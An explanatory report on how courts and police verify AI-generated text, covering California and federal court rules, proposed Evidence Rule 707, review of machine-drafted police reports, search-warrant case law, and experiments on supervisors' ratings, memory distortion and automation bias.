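California's Judicial Council, which makes rules for the state's courts, adopted Rule of Court 10.430 in July 2025. The rule requires any court that allows generative AI to adopt a policy under which staff must take reasonable steps to verify the output and correct errors. It covers judges only in work outside their role of deciding cases. For that role, a nonbinding companion standard advises them to take similar steps. Neither text defines reasonable steps, so a court could accept a careful read-through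 or require a source check.

According to Campos, a California appellate court reprimanded a trial judge in March 2026 for signing an order without checking the parties' citations. She said the decision, *Campos v. Munoz*, warned judges that they can be disciplined for signing AI-generated work unchecked. The case also shows that false citations can reach an order even if the judge and clerks never use an AI tool, because courts often base orders on the lawyers' papers.

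California's SB 574, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires lawyers to personally verify every citation in their court filings, according to Medeiros and Ross's *AI in Litigation*. They must also take reasonable steps to verify other AI-generated content, and must disclose its use in documents they submit to a court. In federal courts, lawyers who sign a filing already certify that existing law or a reasonable argument supports it. Officials have considered adding a certification about AI to that rule, but committee papers for an October 2026 meeting advised against it on the grounds that judges already have the tools they need, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026).

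Under the judiciary's guidance in England and Wales, judges are personally responsible for material produced in their name and should check AI output before relying on it. Luck's *Police officers at risk of accidentally committing misconduct by using AI inappropriately* reports advice from the Courts and Tribunals Service that a person must have "reviewed, verified and approved" every AI output. Utah's police law requires only that the author has read and reviewed the report. If verifying means more than reading carefully, it must involve comparing the output with something else.

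### How a judge's duty differs from an officer's

Police officers in Utah and California must sign a certification when AI has helped write a report. Their duty is more formal than a judge's, because a judge signs an order to make it effective and the signature includes no statement about how anyone checked the text. But the check itself is stricter under the guidance for judges, which calls for independent verification of the output. An officer could satisfy either police law by comparing the draft with memory.

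A judge's sources are also easier to check than an officer's. The filings and cited cases are already in writing, so a clerk can search them for a name or quotation in minutes, while an officer may have to replay an hour of footage to find one remark. But the officer was at the scene and may notice a false sentence without looking anything up, whereas a judge or clerk who has not read the filings closely would have to check them.

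The biggest difference between a court order and a police report is who sees it next. Both sides in a lawsuit receive the order, already have the case file, and have lawyers with a reason to look for mistakes. Defence lawyers found the errors in the New Jersey opinion, and the defendants found those in the Mississippi order within three days. But a suspect may plead guilty before any lawyer has compared the police report with the footage.

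Once an error is public, an officer is easier to question than a judge. A defence lawyer can question the officer under oath about how a false sentence got into the report. The parties to a lawsuit can ask for a correction or appeal, but they cannot normally ask a judge how he or she wrote an order. Judges Neals and Wingate gave their explanations to a senator. Both wrote that they had taken appropriate action over the staff member's conduct, but neither described that action.

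### Machine output as evidence

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires US federal judges to check that an expert witness's opinion is reliable. A party may be able to avoid this test by presenting a software result without an expert. Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee that reviews these rules, gives an example in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) of a face-recognition result presented by a witness who merely "pressed the button" and does not know how the system works. The defence can question that witness but will not learn why the software chose one face over another.

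Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap. It covers AI output that a party offers without an expert, where a person giving the same opinion would have to be one. In the version the committee revised in May 2026, the party offering the output would have to persuade the judge that each of these statements is more likely true than not:

- The evidence will help the jury, or the judge in a trial without one.
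- It rests on sufficient facts or data.
- Reliable principles and methods produced it.
- The system applied those methods reliably to the facts of the case.

The party would ordinarily need an expert to explain this to the judge, though not necessarily to testify before the jury. In exceptional circumstances, the judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests that show a low error rate. The party would also have to tell the other side in advance that it planned to use the evidence.

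The committee's draft note says judges should consider whether anyone has tested the system in conditions like those of the case and whether evaluators independent of the developer have had access to it. They should also consider which records the system keeps and deletes, and whether someone else can reproduce or audit the result. A result would be hard to reproduce or audit if the product had discarded its original output.

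A judge applying Rule 707 would assess whether a system is reliable enough for this kind of use, while an officer who replays the footage before filing a document checks whether one sentence is true. Suppose a face-recognition system names the wrong person in 1% of tests under similar conditions. A judge might admit its result, and the match shown to the jury could still be wrong. The draft note therefore suggests that judges consider warning jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable because a machine produced it.

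The rule has the advantage of involving the opposing side in the check. Nobody argues against a police officer who is about to sign a report, but the defence could challenge the test results and bring its own expert. That helps only a defendant who can find and pay for an expert. The National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports the concern that the cost of technical experts would favour the richer side.

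The rule would also leave out much of what police software produces. An officer's eyewitness account is not expert testimony, so a machine-drafted report would probably fall outside the rule. So would a face match that detectives used to find a suspect but prosecutors never showed to a jury. And the rule applies to trials, so it would do little for defendants who plead guilty.

The committee published the proposal in August 2025, after an 8–1 vote in which the Justice Department dissented. It then held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026). Some commenters thought there was not yet a problem to solve. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties were already presenting AI results without experts, especially in criminal cases.

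Most commenters thought the original term, "machine-generated" evidence, was too broad. The American Association for Justice argued that it could make routine location data and surveillance footage harder to admit. The revised draft refers to artificial intelligence instead, but Baker Botts reported that the outside experts who spoke to the committee on 15 October 2026 still struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software.

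Rule 707 does not address output that a party passes off as a genuine recording. The committee has drafted a separate rule for these deepfakes but has held it back, partly because only 15 of 931 judges in a survey had dealt with the issue. Under the draft, a party claiming that AI fabricated an item would first have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The party offering the item would then have to show that it was more likely authentic than not.

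Rule 707 is not in force and may never be. In May 2026, the committee decided against publishing the revised version for the further round of comments it would need before going ahead. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that month that any version was more than three years from taking effect. *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026) reported that by 3 November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules project. For now, a party that presents AI output without an expert must still show that the evidence is authentic, but Furman's committee considers that a significantly lower standard than showing it is reliable.

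## Arguments about who should do the review

Some supporters of drafting software think the officer's own check is enough. Others want a supervisor to verify the report as well, or someone independent to compare it with the recording. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) wants officers to stop using machine drafts. Much of the disagreement is about how far officers can trust their memory after reading the software's version of events.

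### The officer's own check

The argument for having the reporting officer review the draft is that the officer was there. He or she can compare it with what he or she saw, smelled and feared, and will have to defend it in court. Eric Atstupenas, who takes no side on the software, told police chiefs, "The language model was not there, only the officer was", according to Police1. This matters most when an officer has used force, because the officer's perceptions are central to judging whether the force was justified, and a sergeant or an auditor cannot supply them.

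Ann O'Brien, the city councilwoman who pushed for Phoenix's pilot of Draft One, defends having officers check their own drafts. She told ABC15 that officers cannot simply accept a draft, because they must find a deliberate error planted in each one and then sign an attestation. The planted error reasonably addresses the worry that officers will sign without reading, but it may be so obvious that they can find it without checking the source. In *Police Departments Shouldn't Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports*, a paper for the ACLU, Stanley (2024) gives the example of a flying squirrel entering the scene. He also quotes Axon's chief executive as conceding that most agencies did not want to use the feature.

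Having been at the scene also helps an officer less when checking what other people said. An officer who took accounts from four relatives in a noisy kitchen will remember his own fear better than which brother mentioned the knife. If the draft credits the wrong brother, the officer may not notice.

Two orders from Arizona suggest that a signature may not satisfy a court either. In October 2026, a state trooper arrested a man for drunk driving. The trooper's report ended with a notice that Truleo's software had helped write it and that every fact came from his account. According to ABC15's *Court releases DUI suspect after AI-generated police report* (2026), Daniel Fenzel, a court commissioner in Maricopa County, could not find probable cause, or reasonable grounds to believe that the man had committed a crime. The trooper's original account was not in the file, so Fenzel could not tell which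 allegations the software had written. He released the man, who later faced charges.

Raul Garcia, who represents the trooper's department, says in Pereira and Watts's *AI in arrest report prompts judge to release DUI suspect* that troopers must check a draft against the footage and that a supervisor must then review it. But the notice on the report mentioned neither check, so Fenzel could not tell from it whether anyone had done them.

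In the other case, an officer in Gilbert had signed Axon's standard statement, and department rules also required a supervisor to approve the report. Fenzel found probable cause for the misdemeanours but gave the narrative limited weight because he did not know how much the AI had contributed, according to ABC15's *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives*. He rejected a felony charge for an unrelated reason: the narrative did not show a threat of imminent injury. Gilbert's police knew of no other commissioner in the county who had raised the issue, so these orders reflect one man's view. Still, a signature shows only that the officer accepts the text, and Fenzel wanted to know where it came from.

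The county's prosecutors have offered police a sample disclosure in which the officer states that AI helped only with grammar, organisation, formatting and clarity, and that the officer supplied all the facts. An officer who used Draft One could hardly sign that honestly, because the software takes facts from the camera's audio.

### A supervisor's check

Robert Dowd, a retired New Jersey police chief, wants supervisors to take as much responsibility for a report as its author. Supervisors have traditionally reviewed reports for completeness, grammar and legal sufficiency. In *Your officers are already using AI for reports*, Dowd (2026) argues that this is no longer enough, because software can produce a polished, well-organised report that is wrong. He wants sergeants to also ask whether the report reflects what happened.

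He gives them three warning signs: a sudden improvement in an officer's writing, stock conclusions such as "the subject was evasive", and a timeline that seems too tidy. A suspicious sergeant can ask the officer to describe the incident aloud. The signs should help expose secret use of a chatbot. They are less useful in a department that allows drafting software, where accurate and inaccurate reports will both read smoothly. The spoken account is an easy way to test whether the officer can support the report, but an officer who has just read the draft may repeat its mistakes.

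Dowd's own example depends on body-camera footage. A sergeant finds the description of a driver's nervous behaviour vague, watches the video and learns that the driver's hands were shaking and that he kept glancing at the centre console. Without the video, the sergeant could have sent the report back but could not have known what was missing.

Suppose officers produce 1,000 machine-drafted reports, and 200 of the drafts contain one material error each. If the officers catch 60% of the errors, or 120, then 80 remain. These rates are invented to show the arithmetic and are not estimates of how well officers or sergeants perform.

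| Hypothetical second check | Errors it receives | Errors it catches | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Supervisor reads without the recording and catches a tenth | 80 | 8 | 72 |
| Supervisor uses the recording and independently catches half | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| Supervisor would catch half of all errors, but mostly the obvious ones | 80 | 16 | 64 |
| Supervisor catches half, but authors relax and catch only 20% | 160 | 80 | 80 |

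"Independently" means that an error the author missed is no harder for the supervisor to spot than any other. In practice, both are likely to notice an obvious error and miss a plausible one. Say that half of the 200 errors are obvious and half are plausible, and that authors catch 90 of the obvious ones and 30 of the plausible ones, which is still 60% overall. A supervisor who catches 90% of obvious errors and 10% of plausible ones would find half of the errors if checking all 200. But the authors have already removed most of the obvious errors, so the supervisor receives 10 obvious and 70 plausible ones, catches 9 of the obvious ones and 7 of the plausible ones, and leaves 64.

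The last row shows what could happen if officers rely on the sergeant to find their mistakes. The officers catch 20% of errors instead of 60%, and as many errors remain as with no second check. A supervisor's check is therefore worth adding only if the supervisor uses the recording and officers still review their own reports carefully.

### An independent comparison with the recording

Even a sergeant who watches the footage may have a reason not to question parts of a draft report. If the draft makes an unlawful search look lawful, correcting it could expose the officer to discipline and the sergeant's unit to criticism. A reviewer outside the chain of command has less to lose.

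Criminal Legal News' *Generative Suspicion* comes closest to demanding this kind of review. It advises defence lawyers to presume that any narrative written or edited with AI is unreliable until someone can trace each fact to its source and independently verify it. A defence lawyer has a strong reason to look for errors that hurt the client, but can do so only after police have filed the report. To protect people who plead guilty early, someone else would have to do this check before the prosecutor decides on charges.

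One objection to checking reports against the recording is the time it takes. If each of the 1,000 hypothetical reports came with 30 minutes of footage, watching all of it once would take 500 hours, and a reviewer who found 40 errors would spend 12.5 hours on each. A sergeant who spent five minutes reading each report without the footage would finish in about 83 hours, but if that turned up only eight errors, each would still take more than 10 hours. A department could also have an outsider check a sample, although errors in the other reports would remain.

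The recording is also incomplete. Stanley points out that what footage shows depends on the camera's angle, the lighting and the microphone's position. An independent reviewer might remove a true statement that the officer smelled alcohol because nobody mentioned it on the audio. It would make more sense for the reviewer to check what people said and did on the recording, and for the officer to remain responsible for what only the officer perceived. If the two disagree, the reviewer can note the disagreement and leave both versions in the file.

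### The case against any machine draft

Andrew Ferguson, a law professor at George Washington University, argues that drafting software changes the account before anyone reviews it. Mary Fan, who reviewed his article in 2025 for the legal journal Jotwell, recalls that police policymakers were recently debating whether officers should watch their own footage before writing a report. They worried that officers would adjust their memories to fit the video. An officer who uses drafting software starts from a finished narrative.

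An officer who writes a report from scratch has to decide what happened, in what order, and what justified each action. A machine draft already contains those choices, so the officer decides whether to object to them. Suppose an officer grabbed a man's arm and the man then shouted a threat. If the draft states that the officer took hold of a man who was making threats, every detail is real, but the order has changed. A tired officer may accept the sentence because it sounds right. According to Fan, Ferguson worries about such differences in timing because they can determine whether the officer acted lawfully.

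Stanley objects that starting from a draft based on video footage may alter an officer's memory, because later information can change what a person remembers. He wants officers to give their account before they see any video or other evidence, especially after a police shooting, so that the footage and the officer's memory are two separate pieces of evidence. If the officer starts from the draft, there is only one piece of evidence, the footage, and a summary of it.

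He gives an example of an error that no later reviewer could easily catch. An officer searches someone without a lawful reason, but the camera picks up a background remark that the officer did not hear and that would have justified the search. The software puts the remark in the draft, so the report contains a justification the officer did not have at the time. Checking the draft against the recording would only confirm that the remark was made. A supervisor or an outside auditor would also need to know what the officer had heard, and by then the officer may sincerely believe that he heard the remark.

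The order of steps may matter as much as the reviewer's rank. Stanley proposes that the officer record a spoken account first. Software would then transcribe and lightly tidy it, and the department would keep the audio with the written report. Because the officer would give this account before seeing a machine-generated draft, the proposal avoids the contamination of memory that a later ACLU post on AI-assisted reports called "not even theoretically solvable". The post's claim may still be true of products that show the officer a draft based on footage first.

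A department could adopt this order and still keep its drafting software. The officer would record an account, read the machine draft, then compare both with the footage. A reviewer could see whether the background remark appeared in the first account or only after the software supplied it. The recording would also have given Fenzel the original account that he found missing from the trooper's file. An officer could still lie in the first account, but lying is riskier before the officer knows what the camera captured.

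Ferguson also values the work of writing because having to put reasons on paper reminds officers of the limits on their power, and the paperwork discourages unnecessary arrests. But Fan notes that many officers were copying standard paragraphs and changing the names and dates long before they had AI. Those officers would lose little of the discipline Ferguson wants to preserve by using AI.

Supporters of drafting software reply that a ban would waste time police do not have. The Federation of American Scientists memo cites a national shortage of qualified officers, many of whom spend hours a day on reports. Stanley answers that in the first randomised trial, officers using the software were no faster at writing reports. Ferguson does not call for a ban, but in The Conversation he asked for more state laws, for police to follow the vendors' recommended practices as a minimum, and for scrutiny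 by courts, legal experts and defence lawyers.

### What a signature does in law

Those who think it is enough for officers to check their own reports expect that having to sign them will make officers careful. American law on search warrants gives this view limited support. In *Franks v. Delaware* (1978), a U.S. Supreme Court case, detectives had sworn that they personally spoke to two people at the suspect's workplace about the clothes he usually wore. The defence claimed that these conversations never happened and wanted to call witnesses to prove it.

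The Court ruled that a defendant can challenge a sworn statement behind a warrant if he makes a substantial showing that the officer who swore it included a falsehood knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth. Negligence and innocent mistakes are not enough. After a sufficient showing, the judge sets the false part aside, and the warrant stands if the rest still supports probable cause. Otherwise, the defendant gets a hearing, and if he proves his claim there, the warrant is void and prosecutors cannot use what the search produced.

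If an officer swears to a machine-drafted statement and misses a false sentence that watching two minutes of footage would have exposed, a court would probably call this negligence, and the warrant would survive. An officer who signs without reading is in a weaker position, because the Court required information to be "believed or appropriately accepted" as true, and it is hard to see how anyone could appropriately accept text they have not read. But the Court did not define reckless disregard, so this argument might also fail.

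The wording above the signature could therefore matter. A statement that the officer "reviewed" the text may be true after a quick skim. But an officer who certifies having compared the text with the recording, when a viewing log shows that nobody opened the file, has made a false statement about his or her own conduct. The defence made the same kind of accusation against the detectives in *Franks*. The false certification would not void the warrant by itself, but it would help to show that the officer was reckless about the rest.

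The U.S. Supreme Court also noted that police cannot protect one officer's deliberate lie by having an unsuspecting colleague swear to it. This is little help to the defence when software fabricates a sentence, because software cannot lie deliberately. If the officer sincerely believed the sentence, the defence would have to show that someone was at fault for trusting the software.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Herring v. United States* (2009) leaves some room for that argument. Officers in Alabama arrested Bennie Herring because a neighbouring county's database listed a warrant for him, and they found drugs and a pistol. A court had recalled the warrant five months earlier. A clerk discovered the mistake within 10 to 15 minutes of the first inquiry, when she looked for the paper copy, but the officers had already arrested Herring without waiting for her to check.

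The U.S. Supreme Court ruled five to four that prosecutors could use the evidence because the error was isolated negligence. But it said that excluding evidence can also deter "recurring or systemic negligence" in some circumstances. It added that officers might be reckless to rely on a warrant system if its errors had been shown to be systemic.

A defence lawyer could argue that known faults in drafting software meet this test. The comparison is reasonable because officers in both situations rely on a system that their department maintains or buys. One obstacle is that courts exclude evidence when police misconduct led to an unlawful search or arrest, and officers usually generate a report after the arrest, so a false sentence in the report cannot have caused it. The argument is stronger if police later use the report to obtain a warrant.

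The defendant would also have to prove a pattern. In *Herring*, there was no evidence that errors in the county's system were routine, and a few mistakes from other departments would probably not be enough to prove a pattern. An audit of the department's own reports could provide the evidence, perhaps using deliberately inserted errors to estimate how many errors reviewers miss. In the hypothetical example, 80 of 1,000 reports still contained a material error after their authors had reviewed them. A department that knew this and changed nothing could not easily call the next error isolated. The audit would also weaken a defense based on the department's review rule, because it would show how often the rule failed.

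This gives departments a reason not to measure their errors. Herring warned that the ruling would encourage police to keep their officers ignorant, and the U.S. Supreme Court dismissed that fear as unfounded. Yet a department that deletes its first drafts and never audits its reports would leave a defendant with little evidence of a pattern of errors.

### Whether review should vary with the stakes

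Departments can use different levels of review for different tasks. Calder, Oswald and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI in criminal justice*, list 15 tasks that police in England and Wales could give to language models within five years, from looking up policy to writing witness statements and case summaries. They also describe 17 risks concerning a tool's inputs and outputs, how people evaluate it, and how suppliers build and maintain it. They judge each risk by whether it could wrongly make a case proceed or stop.

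They do not rank the tasks by stakes, but some of their comments suggest a ranking. They expect a tool that answers questions about police policy to be less risky if someone keeps its documents up to date. An officer can also open the policy and read it. Translation may be easier to control than other tasks because people have measured its quality for a long time. A video search that misses some frames may do little harm if nobody would have had time to search the footage by hand.

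Witness statements need more careful review than policy answers. Calder and colleagues cite a trial in Hertfordshire in which the software described a woman as having average height and brown hair, although nobody had described her in the interview. An invented detail can make a weak case look strong, or ruin a good one by giving the defence a way to attack a truthful witness. Even if police correct the detail before the witness signs, they should list the faulty draft among the material they disclose to the defence. It would be reasonable to let officers check policy answers themselves but require that witness statements be compared with the recording.

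The seriousness of the offence is a poor guide on its own to which reports most need review. Stanley notes that in minor cases the police report is often the only account apart from the defendant's, while serious cases usually have other evidence but more severe consequences. Calder and colleagues see greater risks where people have fewer legal protections, such as in prison disciplinary hearings or when a single magistrate decides a case on the papers in private. They also cite figures showing that 73% of cases in magistrates' courts and 61% in the Crown Court end in a guilty plea. A shoplifting report that nobody will contest may need a source check more than a murder report that a defence team will examine closely.

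Draft One's default settings already limit it to lower-stakes incidents by blocking reports on felonies and arrests. But according to Stanley, Axon executives said publicly that most agencies then using the product used it for all incidents. A department that can turn off this limit can presumably also relax a rule about which reports need a second reader.

The stakes can also rise after the review. Calder and colleagues warn about chains of tools, in which one product's output becomes the next one's input. An officer might translate an interview with one tool and use another to turn the translation into a witness statement. An error in the translation could then pass into a case summary and influence the sentence a judge imposes after a guilty plea. The officer who checked the translation may have treated it as routine and could not have known that a judge would later rely on it.

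## Experiments on people reviewing machine-drafted reports

The effectiveness of a review rule depends on reviewers' ability to find errors, but the main experiments on machine-drafted police reports have not measured that ability directly. In two of them, experts rated finished reports. In a third, people read a report containing false details and then took a memory test. The clearest evidence on how often people miss a machine's mistakes comes from older research in a flight simulator.

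### Supervisors who rated 80 reports

In a 2026 experiment, the criminologist and former police officer Ian Adams and his colleagues asked 92 American police supervisors to rate reports without knowing which ones involved AI. All were sergeants or above and had been responsible for approving reports for an average of 21.8 years. They made 354 evaluations of 80 reports. Officers had used Draft One for 20 of the 80, according to the ACLU.

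The reports came from a randomised trial, apparently the test of Draft One that Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024) described in *No man's hand*. Randomisation strengthens the design because, if officers had chosen whether to use the software, their writing ability might have influenced the choice.

The supervisors' separate ratings, combined into an overall quality score, showed no difference between the two kinds of report. They approved about 22% of each. They also could not tell which reports involved AI. Shown one of each kind, they would have picked the one involving AI half the time.

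The exception was accuracy, on which the supervisors rated the AI-assisted reports lower (p = 0.038). If the software made no difference, a gap this large would appear by chance about 4% of the time. Adams estimates that the software moves a report from about the 50th percentile in accuracy to the 36th. If the ratings follow a bell curve, that is a gap of roughly a third of a standard deviation, and a randomly chosen AI-assisted report would get a lower accuracy rating than a randomly chosen unassisted one about 60% of the time.

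This evidence is only suggestive. The study compared the reports on six measures, and with six independent comparisons there is about a one-in-five chance that at least one will produce a p value of 0.038 or lower by luck alone. In the study's favour, all six estimates went against the AI-assisted reports. If the ratings were independent and equally likely to favour either kind of report, all six would point the same way about 3% of the time, which is the other p value the team reports (0.031). But the ratings are not independent, because a supervisor who dislikes a report will probably mark it down on several measures at once.

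The supervisors may have judged accuracy without seeing the recordings. The study's abstract mentions reports but no recordings, and Adams calls the measure "perceived accuracy". Without the recordings, a supervisor can judge only whether a report seems accurate, and a false sentence that fits the rest of the story would not lower the rating.

The ratings therefore do not establish that reports written with Draft One contain more errors. Davis Vanguard's headline, *ACLU Study Reveals AI Police Reports Undermine Accuracy* (2026), makes that stronger claim and credits an ACLU study, although the new ratings came from Adams's team.

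### Did the supervisors notice a problem?

The ACLU found the low accuracy ratings partly reassuring. In its post, it worries that the software's authoritative tone and extensive detail could make its reports look better than an officer's own. The ratings suggested to the ACLU that experienced police managers are not fooled and recognise the software as a step backwards.

Adams and colleagues describe the same result as a failure of oversight. The supervisors gave AI-assisted reports lower marks but approved just as many of them. To keep a false sentence out of the official record, a supervisor has to send the report back, not just give it a low mark on a researcher's form.

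The ACLU's interpretation also confuses an average with an individual judgement. The accuracy gap appears when researchers pool hundreds of evaluations. A sergeant approving a single report has nothing to compare it with, and a tendency to rate such reports slightly lower will not help the sergeant find the sentence that is wrong.

The approval figures are weaker evidence of failure than they look. The supervisors turned down almost four out of five reports of both kinds, so they were not simply approving everything. The team notes that the approval rate matches earlier estimates of how often supervisors approve a report on the first attempt. If the evaluations were spread evenly, only about 88 concerned AI-assisted reports, and about 19 of those ended in approval. With numbers that small, the study could easily have missed a real difference of several percentage points in either direction.

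Adams and colleagues name two specific failures, one of which concerns readability. They analyzed the text and found that the AI-assisted reports were more complex and harder to read, but the supervisors' ratings did not follow either of the team's complexity measures. Readability matters because jurors and other people without police training may have to read the reports.

The other failure involves missing information. The supervisors rated the AI-assisted reports as less complete, as expected of drafts based on a transcript, but approved them no less often. The study's abstract gives no separate p value for completeness, so the difference in ratings could be due to chance. A supervisor without the footage also could not have known what was missing.

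The team recommends retraining supervisors on what quality means in a document for non-specialists. That could help with long words and tangled sentences, but it would not help supervisors find what an officer saw and left out.

On this evidence, supervisors cannot recognise AI use just by reading a report, although Dowd, the retired New Jersey chief, had told them in Police1 that being prepared to recognise it is now "a core requirement of the job". The team recommends "structural substitutes" for departments that expect supervisors to spot AI-written text. The notices that Utah and California require on AI-assisted reports would presumably count, since the sergeant would not have to guess whether AI was used.

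Supervisors may be better at recognising machine-drafted reports from officers they know. Those in the experiment judged reports by strangers. An officer's own sergeant might notice the sudden improvement in writing that Dowd lists as a warning sign. People can sometimes recognise machine text even without knowing the author. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), five university admissions officers rated essays from a set of 100, half of them written by AI. Most could tell AI essays from human ones, though imperfectly, while one gave nearly every essay the same score. Machine-drafted police reports may be harder to recognise because officers edit the drafts and because reports written by people already follow set formulas.

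### Axon's own comparison

Axon reached a more favourable conclusion in *Comparing quality between Officer-only and Draft One report narratives*. The company recruited 24 outside experts in law enforcement, criminal law, and equity and inclusion. Each expert read ten narratives without knowing which were AI-assisted, and had a week to score them from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent) on five qualities. Two experts read each narrative.

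The study began with 120 narratives, but Axon later corrected the number to 118, with 59 written by officers and 59 AI-assisted. It removed one officer's narrative because the reviewers had received only one of its three paragraphs. It removed one AI-assisted narrative because the text mentioned Draft One, which revealed that it was AI-assisted.

| Quality | Average score, officer only | Average score, Draft One |
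|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 3.73 | 3.83 |
| Neutrality | 4.12 | 4.13 |
| Objectivity | 4.11 | 4.12 |
| Terminology | 3.97 | 4.20 |
| Coherence | 3.75 | 4.05 |

Only the differences in terminology (p = 0.033) and coherence (p = 0.019), which includes grammar and spelling, were statistically significant. The experts rated the coherence of officers' own narratives poor or very poor 19 times out of 118, compared with 8 times for the AI-assisted ones. The software seems to help most with the worst writing, which benefits anyone who has to read the reports.

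The list does not include accuracy, yet Axon's summary credits the results partly to careful calibration that "ensures that the generated narratives remain factual and reliable". The experts did not test this claim. Axon describes giving them narratives, not recordings, so a fluent account of something that never happened could have scored 5 on every quality. Even completeness is hard to judge from the text alone. A reader can see that a report lacks a description of the suspect, but not that it leaves out a second witness.

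Axon's study also counted the words that describe a suspect's physical actions and sorted them by intensity, with "run" as very active, "walk" as active and "sit" as passive. The AI-assisted narratives scored 0.76 for very active words, and the officers' own scored 1.9. Axon suggests that milder wording may better support the presumption of innocence, which would be true if officers exaggerate. But if a suspect did run, "walked" is an error, and possibly a material one, since running from the police can help to justify a stop. Telling whether the milder wording is fair or inaccurate requires checking the narratives against their source, which a word count does not do.

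Axon's selection of narratives is another weakness. They came from agencies that had volunteered their data for product development, and Axon does not describe assigning officers to the software at random. The AI-assisted reports may therefore have come from officers or departments that already wrote better reports. The reported sample sizes also conflict. The table of averages gives a sample of 113 for each group, and Kulkarni and colleagues, who published the same scores, describe "113 pairs of reports". Each group had only 59 narratives, so there cannot have been 113 pairs, and 113 is probably the number of ratings.

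The two studies conflict most directly on how easy the reports are to read. Axon interprets its terminology scores to mean that Draft One's language is more accessible to all audiences, while Adams and colleagues found that Draft One's reports had longer words and lower readability. Axon's result depends on experts guessing what the public would understand. Experts may be poor judges of this, since the experienced supervisors' ratings did not track readability. A better test would be to have people who resemble jurors read the reports and answer questions about them.

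### What a false draft does to memory

Stanley and Ferguson argue that a draft can change an officer's account before anyone checks it. *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026) tested part of that argument with 432 participants. Everyone read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident. A day later, they read an AI-generated report of it, which was accurate for some and contained false details for others. They then took memory tests and rated their perceptions of the incident.

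False details in the report significantly worsened participants' memory of the incident and influenced how they viewed it. Because everyone had started with the correct facts, the report probably interfered with what they already knew. The effects were stronger among people who identified strongly with the police. Officers presumably identify with the police more than most people do, which is a reason to worry about the author check.

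The team also tested two safeguards: watching the body-camera footage and actively looking for errors while reading the report. Both reduced the harm. The team calls the safeguards "largely effective" in the journal article but describes "partial protection" in a summary for a May 2026 conference, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026).

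Both descriptions can be true. In an invented example, a false report causes 20 extra wrong answers per 100 questions, and a safeguard prevents 15 of them. The safeguard is largely effective, but a quarter of the harm remains. Neither summary includes an effect size, so it is safer to assume that some distortion remains even when people look for errors or watch the footage.

The experiment supports the ACLU's warning about memory contamination, but it also suggests that a department can reduce the danger without giving up the software. Actively looking for errors worked, which suggests that people can keep an accurate memory despite reading a false draft if they try to. This is especially encouraging for the author check.

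An officer's position differs from that of the participants. Attending a violent incident probably leaves a stronger memory of the main events than reading a summary does, and a patchy memory of who said what. Officers can also request a Draft One report within minutes, when their memory is fresher than the participants' was after a day. The experiment measured memory and perceptions, so it does not show what share of the false details an officer would have deleted before signing.

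Instructions to look for errors may also become less effective as officers get used to the software, as Eric Atstupenas, the Massachusetts police chiefs' lawyer, warned. The experiment could not test this because each participant checked only one report.

In RTI International's criminal justice podcast *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports*, Adams argued that writing is a form of thinking, and that officers who review reports will remember the events less well than officers who write them, even if every draft is accurate. He gave the example of a sergeant who has to recall two reports a year later, one that the sergeant wrote and one that somebody else wrote. He based his argument on experience and research on writing in general, not on a test of police officers. He does not want departments to reject the software. Like Stanley, he suggests that officers give their own account first, in notes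 or speech, and he wants them to edit every sentence of the draft themselves.

### Why people miss what a machine misses

Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, describes the best-known experiment on automation bias, in which 80 students each flew eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. At the same time, they had to press the correct button whenever a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map.

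Half of the students also had a computerised aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, and her team told them that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, but that the other instruments were always right. Of the 100 events over the eight flights, the aid handled 88 correctly, failed to announce six, and gave a false instruction on six.

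| Type of event | Students with the aid | Students without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.03 correct responses on average | 71.85 correct responses on average |
| 6 that the aid failed to announce | 2.44 missed | 0.18 missed |
| 6 on which the aid gave a false instruction | 3.92 instructions followed | No instructions given |

Students without the aid responded to 97% of the six unannounced events, compared with 59% for students with it. The team counted any response, even pressing the wrong button, so the percentages measure whether students noticed that something had happened. The gauges and the map were on the screen the whole time, so students with the aid had evidently stopped watching them as closely.

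When the aid gave a false instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, although a glance at an instrument they knew to be reliable would have shown the instruction was wrong. Nearly a quarter of the students followed all six false instructions, and only one student followed none.

Yet the students with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100, compared with 83.68 for those without it. The aid helped on the many events it got right, and this outweighed the harm on the few it got wrong. Drafting software could likewise improve the average report while making reviewers worse at finding the software's errors. A department that compared only average quality, as Axon did, could miss this.

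The students relied on the aid even though they underestimated its reliability, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. They also reported putting in as much effort as the students without the aid. An officer who sincerely reports reviewing a draft carefully may likewise have checked it less thoroughly than he or she believes.

Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) gives several explanations that Skitka and her colleagues considered. People take mental short cuts. They also tend to work less hard in a group, and may treat the computer as a group member. They may also defer to the computer as an authority. The comparison of students with and without the aid cannot separate these causes. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a later review, gives attention a central role, which fits the students' failure to look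 at gauges in plain view.

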